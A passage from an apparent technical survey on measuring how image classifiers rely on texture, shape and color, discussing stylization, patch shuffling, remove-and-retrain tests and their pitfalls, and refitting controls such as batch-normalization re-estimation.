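The orientation of the shuffling grid can also matter. If the borders of the shuffled squares line up with those of a vision transformer's patches, the network receives every patch intact, but in a new order. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* therefore proposes diamond shuffling, which rotates the grid by 45 degrees and wraps it around the edges of the image so that no pixel is lost.

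Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs without a grid, using a texture synthesis algorithm that generates a new image with a different layout but matching hidden-layer statistics. VGG-16, an older CNN, scored 90.1% on the originals and 79.4% on the scrambled versions, many of which people found very hard to recognize. This suggests that VGG-16 needs little information about overall shape. But the algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, and an image built to match a network's own statistics is an unusually easy test for that kind of network.

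### Stylization

Stylized-ImageNet replaces texture by changing a network's internal description of a photograph. The style-transfer algorithm passes the photograph and a painting through a network, producing a set of feature maps for each (grids of numbers that record where a pattern occurs). It then gives every map x of the photograph the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the corresponding map of the painting:

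x′ = σ_painting × (x − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting

The last step of stylization turns the adjusted feature maps back into a picture. The mean and standard deviation of these maps carry much of the color as well as the texture, so an accuracy drop on stylized images can't separate the effect of changing one from the effect of changing the other. Stylization also adds brushwork, which makes fine contours harder to pick out.

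Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that stylization can badly damage contours. They examined the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. In one image, an elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognizable, and in another, a clock texture hides a bear. Kim and colleagues recruited 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. On new images that Kim and colleagues built to show each property clearly, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

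They also found that the classes whose shapes networks recognized well in the stylized images tended to be those recognized well as edge drawings, but not those recognized well as silhouettes. Stylization therefore seems to keep small edges better than the overall outline, and the transferred texture also contains some shape. This evidence applies only partly to Stylized-ImageNet, because Geirhos and colleagues made the cue-conflict images with a slower algorithm and took the textures from photographs, not paintings.

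Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of removing texture from the effect of the variety that stylization adds. They trained ResNet-18 networks on several versions of photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. One version consisted of edge maps, white-on-black drawings of detected edges, which have no texture or paint. On 400 cue-conflict images, the network trained on ordinary photographs chose the shape 63 times, the one trained on stylized photographs 144 times, and the one trained on edge maps 155 times, so removing texture was enough to make networks choose shape more often.

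However, only training with styles made networks considerably better at handling noise, blur and similar corruptions. The best results came from blending stylized edge maps half and half with ordinary photographs, which restores the texture and makes networks prefer shape much less. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization is best seen as strong data augmentation (training on varied, altered copies). A network that improves after training on stylized images may therefore do so because of the added variety rather than the missing texture.

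### Four measurements of texture and shape

Burgert and colleagues also measured directly what their transformations did to 800 ImageNet photographs. In the formulas below, x is the original photograph in grayscale and x̂ is its transformed version.

Local variance (LV) measures fine contrast. Its value for an image x, V(x), is the variance of brightness within 11-by-11-pixel windows, averaged over the image.

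LV = min(1, V(x̂) / V(x))

High-frequency energy (HFE) is based on the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns from coarse to fine. H(x) is the share of total energy in patterns finer than a cutoff.

HFE = min(1, H(x̂) / H(x))

Edge similarity (ESSIM) and gradient correlation (GC) are the two measures of shape. Let g_h and g_v be the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness between neighboring pixels, and let E = √(g_h² + g_v²) be the edge strength at each point. SSIM is a standard index of the local similarity between two images, and corr is the ordinary correlation.

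ESSIM = SSIM(E(x), E(x̂))

GC = ½ [corr(g_h(x), g_h(x̂)) + corr(g_v(x), g_v(x̂))]

All four scores are 1 for an unchanged image. A transformation that removes texture well should have low texture scores and high shape scores, and one that removes shape well should have the reverse.

| Transformation | LV | HFE | Texture (mean) | ESSIM | GC | Shape (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.521 | 0.737 | 0.855 | 0.796 |
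| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.349 | 0.744 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
| Patch shuffle, 6×6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 | 0.176 |
| Patch rotation, 6×6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 | 0.293 |

The main text calls the combined scores harmonic means, but the appendix defines them as ordinary averages, and the numbers match the appendix. For Gaussian blur, the average of 0.744 and 0.579 is 0.662, while the harmonic mean would be 0.651. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

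Burgert and colleagues prefer the bilateral filter because it balances the two goals best. Its advantage over Gaussian blur comes entirely from gradient correlation, since both filters do equally well on edge similarity. By the paper's measures, the bilateral filter also leaves about half the texture in place, so a model that stays accurate on the filtered images may be using the remaining texture.

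The texture scores measure more than texture. A black silhouette on white has no texture, but its outline produces local variance and high-frequency energy. The cutoff for "high" frequency is also low enough that, in a 224-pixel image, it includes every pattern that repeats at least once per 20 pixels, such as the spacing of many object parts.

Both texture scores are also capped at 1, since each formula takes the smaller of 1 and the ratio. Patch shuffling adds sharp borders, which should raise variance and high-frequency energy above their original levels, but the table would show 1.000 however large the increase. Patch rotation also scores 1.000, even though it turns vertical wood grain horizontal.

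None of the four scores can measure what grayscale conversion removes if the researcher first converts the original to gray, as the formulas require. The edge between the red berry and the dark green leaf is then missing from both images. Jiang and colleagues report grayscale scores of 0.994 to 0.996 on all four, but one would expect such high scores even if the conversion had erased many outlines.

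Jiang and colleagues' chief objection to the shape scores is that they mainly measure whether edges have stayed in place. In their test, moving a photograph five pixels sideways left the object perfectly recognizable but sharply lowered edge similarity and gradient correlation. Both scores compare the two images at the same position, and edges are only a few pixels wide, so after the shift most edges no longer overlap with their originals. Their own shape transformation, a smooth warp, gets a gradient correlation of 0.015, lower than patch shuffling at 0.147, even though a warp keeps the parts of an object connected. They conclude that such scores can confirm that a transformation affects its target but not how much class information it destroys, and they propose a separate index for that.

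### Training a network that can use only the removed property

A stronger check is to train a network that has access only to the property the transformation supposedly removed. If the transformation worked, this network should fail on the transformed images. BagNets make this check possible for fine texture. Brendel and Bethge built them by replacing most of the 3-by-3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters, so each final feature depends on one small window of the image. The network computes a score for every class from each window, then averages the scores across the image. Because the order of the windows doesn't affect the average, the network cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts.

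Geirhos and colleagues trained some BagNets on ordinary ImageNet and others on Stylized-ImageNet, then tested each on new images of the kind it was trained on. BagNet-9, which uses 9-by-9-pixel windows, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs and 10.0% of stylized ones. With 17-pixel windows, the scores were 80.3% and 29.3%, and with 33-pixel windows, 86.4% and 48.9%. Accuracy fell far less for a full ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a clear sign that stylization removes local texture and forces a network to combine information from across the image.

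The evidence is good for windows of 9 pixels, where local detail that was enough to classify most ordinary photographs is nearly useless after stylization. Unlike local variance, this check measures information about the class. Some of that information remains, since top-five accuracy is still above the 0.5% expected from guessing. Small windows also contain color and short pieces of contour, which stylization alters too, so the 60-point fall can't be attributed to texture alone.

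Results for the larger windows are harder to interpret. BagNet-33 still classifies nearly half of the stylized images correctly, perhaps using coarse texture that survived stylization or small shapes such as beaks. Geirhos and colleagues' broad definition of texture adds to the difficulty, because each bottle in their bottle texture may be much wider than 9 pixels.

A BagNet's low score can also mean that the network failed to learn features that were in the images. Brendel and Bethge present BagNets as a lower bound on how well a task can be solved from details of a given size, so a better network might score higher with the same 9-pixel windows. The check also doesn't measure what stylization does to contours, or whether a standard ResNet-50 relies on texture in ordinary photographs.

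The same check would work for the bilateral filter. If a BagNet-9 trained on filtered photographs still scored close to 70%, the filter would have left most of the useful fine texture in place, whatever the photographs' local variance. Patch shuffling is harder to check this way because it would take a network that can use only the overall arrangement of an object, which a BagNet ignores. A researcher could train a network on silhouettes, but shuffled photographs would be unfamiliar to it, so its failure on them could come from either the lost arrangement or the unfamiliar input.

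## Training a new model on the transformed images

Some researchers test the frozen model and also train a new one on altered photographs. They can then measure four accuracies by testing each model on both the original and the altered images.

| | Tested on ordinary images | Tested on transformed images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary images | The original model's normal accuracy | The frozen model: reliance, lost information and fragility all lower this number |
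| Trained on transformed images | How much of what the new model learned carries over to ordinary images | The retrained model: how well this kind of network can classify using what the transformation left behind |

The information gap and the adaptation gap can be calculated from the normal accuracy and the two numbers in the right-hand column. Many studies leave out the fourth number, the accuracy of a model trained on transformed images and tested on ordinary ones, although measuring it takes almost no extra work once the new model exists.

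### Speckled photographs and repainted photographs

Hooker and colleagues developed the ROAR (remove and retrain) test to evaluate heatmap methods. If a heatmap marks the pixels that matter, removing the top-ranked pixels should make images hard to classify, even for a network trained on such images. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced between 10% and 90% of them with the dataset's average color, and trained five ResNet-50s from scratch for each setting. As a baseline, they removed pixels at random.

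The random baseline is useful here because it doesn't target any property of the image. With 90% of its pixels removed, an ImageNet photograph looks like scattered dots. The table lists this baseline alongside the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet. The last row is for BagNet-9, the network limited to 9-pixel windows.

| Transformation and network | Ordinary → ordinary | Ordinary → transformed | Transformed → transformed | Transformed → ordinary | Information gap | Adaptation gap |
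|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels removed, ResNet-50 (top choice) | 76.68% | 0.5% | 63.53% | not reported | 13.2 | 63.0 |
| Stylized, ResNet-50 (top five) | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% | 13.9 | 62.6 |
| Stylized, BagNet-9 (top five) | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% | 60.0 | 8.6 |

The frozen ResNet-50 was almost useless on the speckled photographs, but a new one trained on them lost only 13 points of accuracy. Only about 5,000 of the 50,000 pixels in a 224-by-224 image remain, but a missing pixel is on average less than two pixels from the nearest remaining one. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so the new network could recover most of the picture. Most of the frozen network's failure was therefore probably due to fragility. Some of it may have been due to reliance on fine detail, which the speckle destroys. The new network could use coarser information instead.

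Stylizing images is very different from removing a random 90% of their pixels, but it produces almost the same two gaps in ResNet-50. The match is partly a coincidence, because Hooker and colleagues measured top-1 accuracy and Geirhos and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy. Still, it shows that the sizes of the gaps reveal little about their cause. Nobody would conclude from the pixel-removal result that ResNet-50 relies on a random 90% of pixels, and the 63-point adaptation gap on stylized images is no better evidence that it relies on texture.

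BagNet-9 also lost nearly 70 points on stylized images, but retraining recovered only 8.6 of them. The information gap therefore depends on both the network and the images.

The fourth accuracy is useful for interpreting the Stylized-ImageNet results. The ResNet-50 trained only on repainted photographs was more accurate on ordinary photographs than on new repainted ones. One likely reason is that the training set contained tens of thousands of painting styles, so ordinary surfaces were like one more style. Another is that ordinary photographs have cleaner contours.

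On the same unaltered photographs, the network trained on ordinary images scores 10.3 points higher in top-five accuracy than the one trained on transformed images, and 16 points higher in top-one accuracy (76.13% versus 60.18%). This gap roughly measures the benefit of learning from real textures and colors, though part of it may come from the second network's unfamiliarity with ordinary photographs.

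When the answer matched either the shape or the texture in Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images, the ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape 22% of the time, and the ResNet-50 trained on repainted images chose it 81% of the time. The retrained network's 79.0% accuracy on repainted photographs therefore comes from a network that works differently from the original.

### Why a new model is a poor witness for the old one

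Hooker and colleagues generated the 16-input artificial data described earlier with this formula:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The list a is zero except in its first four entries. The list d spreads one shared noise value, η, across all 16 inputs, and ε adds separate noise to each input. The frozen model uses the 12 inputs without signal to help cancel the shared noise.

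Round numbers in place of the random ones show how large this effect can be. Let the first four entries of a be 1. Let the first four entries of d be 1, 1, 1 and −1, and let each of the other 12 be either 1 or −1. The least-squares model then gives weights of about 7/8, 7/8, 7/8 and 9/8 to the four inputs with signal. Each of the other 12 gets a weight of 1/8, with the opposite sign to its entry in d. The shared noise in the weighted sum cancels:

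3 × 7/8 − 9/8 − 12 × 1/8 = 0

Accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(r)/π, where r is the ratio of signal to noise in the weighted sum. With all 16 inputs, r is 1.94 and the model is 85% accurate. Setting the 12 inputs to zero, their average value, brings back a shared noise of 1.5η against a signal of 0.375z, so r falls to 0.25 and accuracy to 58%. A new model trained on the four remaining inputs learns weights in the proportions 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 3/2, which also cancel the shared noise, and is 83% accurate.

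Removing the 12 inputs therefore cost the old model 27 points, although a new model could do almost as well without them.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the heatmap, but they argue that the results are still meaningful. If the retrained model's accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't drop, either the original model didn't use those inputs or other inputs contained the same information.

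The first inference is reasonable when researchers used a heatmap of the original model to pick the inputs, but weaker when they picked the transformation in advance. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that standard learning theory doesn't guarantee that a trained model uses every relevant feature. A drop after retraining therefore shows only that the transformation removed information that this kind of network can use and can't replace.

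### Redundant properties

When two properties contain the same information, the retrained model can switch from one to the other, as with the gray fruit, so retraining does not show which one the original model relied on.

Hooker and colleagues address this by removing inputs in steps. If several inputs are redundant, accuracy should stay flat until the last of them is removed and then fall sharply.

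This works for pixels, which a researcher can remove a few at a time in any order. Color and shape can't be removed in small pieces, so the nearest equivalent is to train on images without color, without shape, and without either. If accuracy stays high when each property is removed alone but collapses when both are removed, the two are redundant. That result describes the dataset, and the original model could still have been using either property.

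### When the removal gives away the label

Retraining can also make a removal look harmless because the new model learns to use traces of the removal. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a blank area on the left in some images and on the right in others. A new model can classify the images perfectly from the position of the blank area, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a low score.

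They measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks (the patterns of removed pixels), without any pixel values. With masks from one heatmap method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images.

Their analysis uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after the removal. Then:

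I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the class information in the altered image, which limits the retrained model's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixel values, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If one fixed color marks every removed pixel, anyone can work out the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

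*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the same problem as a spurious correlation between mask and label that the retrained model exploits.

Rong and colleagues address this problem by filling the holes so that they are hard to find. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbors and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones), then add a little random noise. They ranked eight heatmap methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. With a fixed filler color, the two rankings were unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new filler, the correlation was 0.61.

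Rankings with and without retraining also came to agree closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is unnecessary if the filler is good. Their version without retraining, ROAD (remove and debias), takes less than 1% of the computing time. The agreement is about the order of heatmap methods, so it doesn't show that a frozen and a retrained network lose the same accuracy.

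Researchers still consider the leak a problem. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a new heatmap method, reports ROAD scores on three ImageNet classifiers because of it.

Grayscale conversion, blur and stylization with a random painting are safer in this respect because they change the whole of every image, so there is no mask for the new model to learn from. The problem remains when the removed region differs from image to image. If a researcher cuts out the object to test whether a network uses the background, the hole has the object's outline, which the new model could use to classify the image.

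### The layout of what is removed

Retrained accuracy also depends heavily on where the missing pixels are. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) compared randomly deleting scattered pixels with randomly deleting a single rectangle of the same total area on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. Neither method used any knowledge of a model.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
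|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, retrained accuracy | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle, retrained accuracy | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

ROAR scores a heatmap as better when accuracy is lower, so a heatmap that marks a compact blob has a large advantage over one that marks scattered points. Song and colleagues tested this by smoothing heatmaps before using them. Smoothing uses only the map itself, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the model. Yet smoothing with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81, so hiding the removed pixels, as ROAD does, doesn't remove this bias.

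They also give a proof with two coin flips. Each image consists of two coins, and its label is the first coin. One heatmap correctly marks the coin that is important to a model, which is the first coin in half the cases and the second in the other half. Removing the marked coin leaves the label visible half the time, so the best retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. A second heatmap always marks the first coin, whatever the model does. Removing that coin always removes the label, so retrained accuracy falls to 50%, and the second heatmap gets a better grade even though it contains no information about the model.

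Song and colleagues recommend that researchers who use ROAR or ROAD also report how blurry each heatmap is, because blurriness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy between methods. They don't advise against using ROAR or ROAD.

The same lesson applies to tests of color, texture and shape. If retrained accuracy is much lower on shuffled images than on blurred ones, the gap may reflect how thoroughly each operation destroys what neighboring pixels have in common, and the original network's preferences don't affect it.

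### Leftover information

Hooker and colleagues' most surprising result was that three popular heatmap methods did no better than random removal. New networks often scored higher when trained on images missing the pixels a heatmap ranked as most important than on images missing the same number of random pixels. Cai and colleagues reproduced this pattern but argue that the test was at fault. When they removed 90% of the pixels from CIFAR-10 images, a new network scored 63.3% if the pixels were chosen at random and between 74.1% and 84.2% if they were chosen by one of three heatmap methods. On handwritten digits, the new network scored 78.6% with random removal and 97.0% with integrated gradients, one of those methods.

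They attribute this to negative scores in the heatmaps. A pixel gets a negative score when it counts as evidence for another class, and ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so those with negative scores remain.

Suppose a set of photographs has 80 striped tigers and 20 striped cats. Stripes are evidence for "tiger", so they get high scores in the tiger photographs and negative scores in the cat photographs. ROAR deletes the stripes from the tigers and leaves them on the cats. Striped animals were cats 20% of the time in the original photographs but are always cats in the altered ones, so the new network can learn that stripes mean "cat", a rule that would have been useless before. Similarly, removing the high-scoring parts of a 7 can leave a shape that looks like a 1, and the new network learns that this shape means 7.

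The obvious fix is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. In one example from Cai and colleagues, this brought retrained accuracy to 6% below the level for random removal, as expected if the heatmap had found the pixels that matter. They prefer a different fix, keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest. Integrated gradients then does well on all three of their small datasets. On STL-10, networks trained on the 10% of pixels it ranked highest scored 72.0%, compared with 60.2% for a random 10%.

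Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, and found that it barely distinguished one heatmap method from another. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed maps that have negative scores with maps that don't. The leak that Rong and colleagues found could also raise scores on the repaired test, because the surviving pixels still form a pattern that depends on the original network's answer. Cai and colleagues suggest reading such tests together, since even a flawed test can be useful beside another with different flaws.

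Whole-image transformations have no negative scores, but they leave traces of what they are meant to remove, such as the texture that survives a bilateral filter. A frozen network may be unable to use these faint traces, but a new network can learn to use them during training. High accuracy after retraining on filtered photographs is therefore weak evidence that shape is enough to classify them.

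### Training on one property at a time

Some researchers instead train new networks on images that contain only one property, so there is no original model whose behavior they need to interpret.

In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) made three versions of each photograph. The shape version is a map of the object's estimated depth, cut out along its outline. The texture version consists of four gray patches from inside the object. The color version scrambles the positions of the image's wave patterns, which keeps its colors but leaves no recognizable form. The researchers trained a separate ResNet-18 on each version, using three sets of ImageNet classes chosen because shape, texture or color seemed to define them.

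They also showed the altered images to 109 people, who chose from the same classes and had two example photographs of each. The table gives the networks' accuracy first and the people's second.

| Classes selected for | Shape only | Texture only | Color only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (12 classes) | 90% / 90.0% | 84% / 49.0% | 71% / 16.8% |
| Texture (14 classes) | 64% / 33.1% | 81% / 40.0% | 65% / 11.1% |
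| Color (17 classes) | 70% / 32.3% | 73% / 19.7% | 82% / 46.5% |

Ge and colleagues emphasize that networks and people both did best with the property each set was selected for. That is partly built in, because the researchers chose the classes by that criterion. The results with the other properties are more interesting. On classes selected for shape, where guessing would score about 8%, a network scored 71% with only color, and people scored 17%. Color was therefore very informative about these classes, but people made little use of it. How informative a property is in a dataset can be a poor guide to what a particular person or network relies on.

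The properties also aren't perfectly separated. Scrambling the positions of wave patterns keeps their strengths, so the color images still contain some information about how coarse or fine the original texture was.

Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, applied the idea to a harder task, labeling every pixel of a scene with a class such as road, car or sky. They trained up to 14 networks on each of three image collections, two of real photographs and one of simulated street scenes, with each network learning from a different property or combination of properties. To isolate color, they left the images unaltered and restricted the network to one pixel at a time, so it couldn't learn any pattern. To isolate texture, they cut patches from inside objects, stitched them into a mosaic for each class, and filled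 random regions of a new image with pieces of these mosaics. To isolate shape, they used drawings of edges or smoothed away the texture.

They trained every network from scratch several times and allowed only cropping and mirroring as augmentation, because random color changes would have mixed the properties again. Neither shape nor texture clearly dominated, and shape combined with color did surprisingly well without texture. The ranking of the combinations was almost the same for a CNN and a transformer. Networks trained on shape were better at small objects and at the borders between objects.

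Training on combinations is also the most direct way to detect redundancy. If a model trained on shape and color does nearly as well as one trained on all the properties, texture adds little beyond the other two. These results are compatible with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that an ordinary ResNet-50 follows texture, because that finding is about which property a trained classifier relies on. A network can learn a task well from shape and still rely more on texture when both are available.

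### Networks trained on gray photographs

The simplest version of this experiment uses grayscale images. In 2018, Xie and Richmond trained Inception-V3, a CNN, on gray copies of ImageNet as a starting point for networks that classify X-rays. They found no significant loss of accuracy on ImageNet compared with training in color, and concluded that color isn't critical for classifying natural images.

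That conclusion is sound for the dataset. Averaged over 1,000 classes, brightness provides nearly everything that color contributes. But a network trained in color may still use color. The average can also hide classes for which removing color lowers accuracy, most likely those, such as tennis balls, on which GoogLeNet lost most of its accuracy when the images were gray.

The ImageNet result may also not carry over to other fields. Burgert and colleagues find that models for everyday photographs favor shape, medical imaging models favor color, and satellite or aerial imaging models favor texture. Retraining on gray images could therefore lower a skin-lesion classifier's accuracy much more than it lowered Inception-V3's.

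### Two medical cases

Retraining is the right method when the question is about the data. Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, although doctors know of no visible sign of it. To find where this information lies, they filtered chest X-rays to keep only the coarse or only the fine detail. The networks still predicted race from some X-rays so degraded by the filter that people could not make out any anatomy. A network trained only on ordinary X-rays would almost certainly fail on such images, as the frozen ResNet-50 did on speckled photographs, so a result like this depends on training with filtered ones.

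The finding matters for privacy and fairness because deleting one band of detail can't remove the information. But retraining can't show which band a network uses when it has the whole X-ray, because several bands are each sufficient and the network could rely on any of them.

In a 2019 study of skin cancer, Bissoto and colleagues removed the lesions from the photographs in two widely used collections and trained new networks on what was left. Covering only the lesion leaves its outline visible, and an irregular outline is a sign of melanoma, so they also tried covering it with a rectangle, and with a larger rectangle that hid the lesion's size as well. Even without any information about the lesion, the networks scored above a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance.

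This is strong evidence that the collections contain clues unrelated to the disease, perhaps from differences in how clinics took the photographs. Bissoto and colleagues also took it as a strong sign that models use such clues, but their networks had nothing else to learn from. A classifier trained on complete photographs might use the same clues or rely mainly on the lesion. Testing that classifier on photographs with the background changed and the lesion left in place would help show which.

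## Augmentation-matched baselines and partial refitting

When a frozen network fails on altered images, it is hard to tell whether it relied on the altered feature or the images were unfamiliar. A retrained network may solve the task in a new way. Researchers can instead let part of the original network adjust to the altered images and keep the rest fixed. The less the network changes, the more a recovery in accuracy reveals about the original model. The table lists the options, roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

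| Control | What may change | Labeled images needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Output calibration | A correction to the final class scores | No, only the original model's answers |
| Re-estimated batch-normalization statistics | The stored mean and variance of each feature map | No |
| Refitted normalization scales | One multiplier and one offset for each feature map | Yes |
| Refitted classification layer | The weights that turn the last hidden layer into class scores | Yes |
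| Full fine-tuning | Every weight, starting from the original values | Yes |
| Retraining | Every weight, starting from random values | Yes |

### Correcting the output scores

A classifier ends by giving each class a score and choosing the class with the highest one. Sridhar and colleagues, whose work on missingness bias came up earlier, leave the network alone and correct only these scores. They run the frozen network on a complete image and note its answer, then mask part of the image and record the new scores, z. After doing this for many images, they fit a correction:

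corrected scores = W z + b

W is a square table of numbers with one row and one column per class, and b adds a fixed amount to each class's score. The fitting procedure chooses W and b so that the corrected scores on the masked image favor the answer the network gave on the complete one. With four classes, the procedure fits 20 numbers, which takes seconds. The problem is also convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

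On medical images, text and tables of patient data, the correction reduced the skew in how often the models predicted each class, often by more than retraining on masked inputs did. Part of that advantage came from fitting a separate correction for each masking level. A single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining.

Less skewed predictions aren't necessarily more accurate, since a model could predict "tumor" and "healthy" at exactly the right rates and still give the wrong answer for many patients. Sridhar and colleagues report in their main text that the correction improved accuracy at every masking level, but they describe the accuracies as comparable in the plot's caption, so the gain was probably small.

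In the fruit example, a correction can recover Model B's accuracy on gray copies but not Model A's. Suppose Model B, which answers by shape, gives "apple" a lead over "pear" of +1 for round fruit and −1 for tapered fruit, and that any gray input adds 2 to this lead. The lead is then +3 or +1 on every gray copy, so the model always answers "apple". Subtracting 2 restores its original answers and raises accuracy on gray copies from 50% to 90%. Model A, which answers by color, produces identical scores for every gray fruit, so no correction can separate them.

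If calibration recovers accuracy, the model's scores on the altered images still distinguished the classes, and at least part of the frozen model's failure came from a systematic shift in those scores. If calibration fails, the model may have relied on the missing property, or the unfamiliar input may have distorted its scores in a way that calibration cannot correct.

This reasoning is safest when there are few classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, and the scores for the 999 wrong classes carry much information about the picture. If a correction uses the scores for other fruits and for baskets to predict "strawberry", it has learned a new rule. To avoid overfitting when there are many classes, Sridhar and colleagues suggest using only the diagonal of W, so that each class's corrected score depends only on its own original score. This also makes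 a recovery in accuracy easier to interpret.

### Re-estimating batch-normalization statistics

Many CNNs, including the standard ResNet-50, use batch normalization. For each feature map, the network subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values in a predictable range. During training, it computes these statistics from the current batch of images. After training, it uses averages stored from the training set. Blur or noise changes the typical values in a feature map, so the stored averages no longer match them, and later layers receive values outside their usual range.

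Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored averages. They passed n altered images through the network without labels, measured the mean and variance of each feature map, and mixed these with the stored values:

new mean = N/(N+n) × stored mean + n/(N+n) × measured mean

The variance follows the same formula. N controls how much the stored values count. They make up two-thirds of the mixture when N = 16 and n = 8, and none of it when N = 0. None of the learned weights change.

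They tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, frost and compression, each at five strengths. A ResNet-50 averaged 39.2% accuracy with the stored statistics, 48.6% when they re-estimated the statistics from eight images at a time, and 50.7% when they used all 50,000. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, got a similar improvement, from 39.2% to 48.7%, and report that about 32 images can be enough.

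Schneider and colleagues argue that the corrupted images must still contain the features the network relies on, because otherwise only new weights could have helped. The argument is strong for the accuracy that was recovered. The procedure uses no labels and changes no weights, so the network could not have learned a new way of classifying.

They also claim that the loss on corrupted images "can mostly be explained" by shifts in the means and variances, but their numbers support this less well. The network scored 76.1% on ordinary photographs, so the corruptions lowered its accuracy by 36.9 points, and re-estimation recovered 11.5 of them, or 31%. Their other evidence is that the error rate rises with the size of the shift, but one would expect the same pattern if stronger corruptions both shifted the statistics more and destroyed more information.

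Re-estimation works only if the images share an alteration. Tests of color or texture meet this condition because researchers apply the same operation to every image. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the corruptions and strengths together, the ResNet-50's error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method also did not help on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, where the error rate stayed above 99%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the models fail on these photographs because of the features they learned to use.

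The control requires batch normalization. Schneider and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 without it, which handled corrupted images somewhat better than the ordinary network but worse than the network with re-estimated statistics. They suspect that the same shift affects these versions but that the learned weights have absorbed it, which makes it harder to fix.

Even if accuracy fully recovers, the network may still rely on a property that the transformation only weakened. Suppose a feature map's responses to fur have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a blur shrinks every response to a fifth of its size. The re-estimated standard deviation is 0.2, and dividing by it restores the original values exactly. Accuracy may well recover because the network can again use the fur texture that the blur was meant to remove, having relied on it all along. Grayscale conversion, by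 contrast, gives any filter that subtracts one color channel from another a constant output. Rescaling can't restore the lost information, so a recovery on gray images can't come from such a filter.

### Refitting the normalization scales

After normalizing a feature map, most networks multiply it by a learned scale and add a learned offset. Mummadi and colleagues refitted only these two numbers per map, using labeled images, and did so separately for each alteration. In the ResNet-18 they used, these numbers make up less than 0.1% of the parameters. The network had learned 20 ImageNet classes from ordinary photographs and scored about 87% on them.

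| Test images | Original scales | Refitted scales |
|---|---|---|
| Stylized photographs | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.0% | 77.3% |
| Speckle noise | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Frost | 66.6% | 81.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.5% | 87.0% |

Every filter stayed the same, so the network must already have computed features that work on these images. But the 26-point recovery in the first row does not show that the original network relied little on texture.

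Mummadi and colleagues also tested the refitted network on cue-conflict images, and the results contradict that conclusion. The original network classified 63 of 400 images by shape, and the network refitted to stylized photographs classified 130 by shape. On the 100 images whose texture also belonged to one of the 20 classes, the number classified by texture fell from 39 to 13. The refitted network therefore recovered accuracy while relying more on shape and less on texture. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that a CNN trained on ordinary photographs does learn shape features but gives them little weight.

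### Refitting the last layer, or all of them

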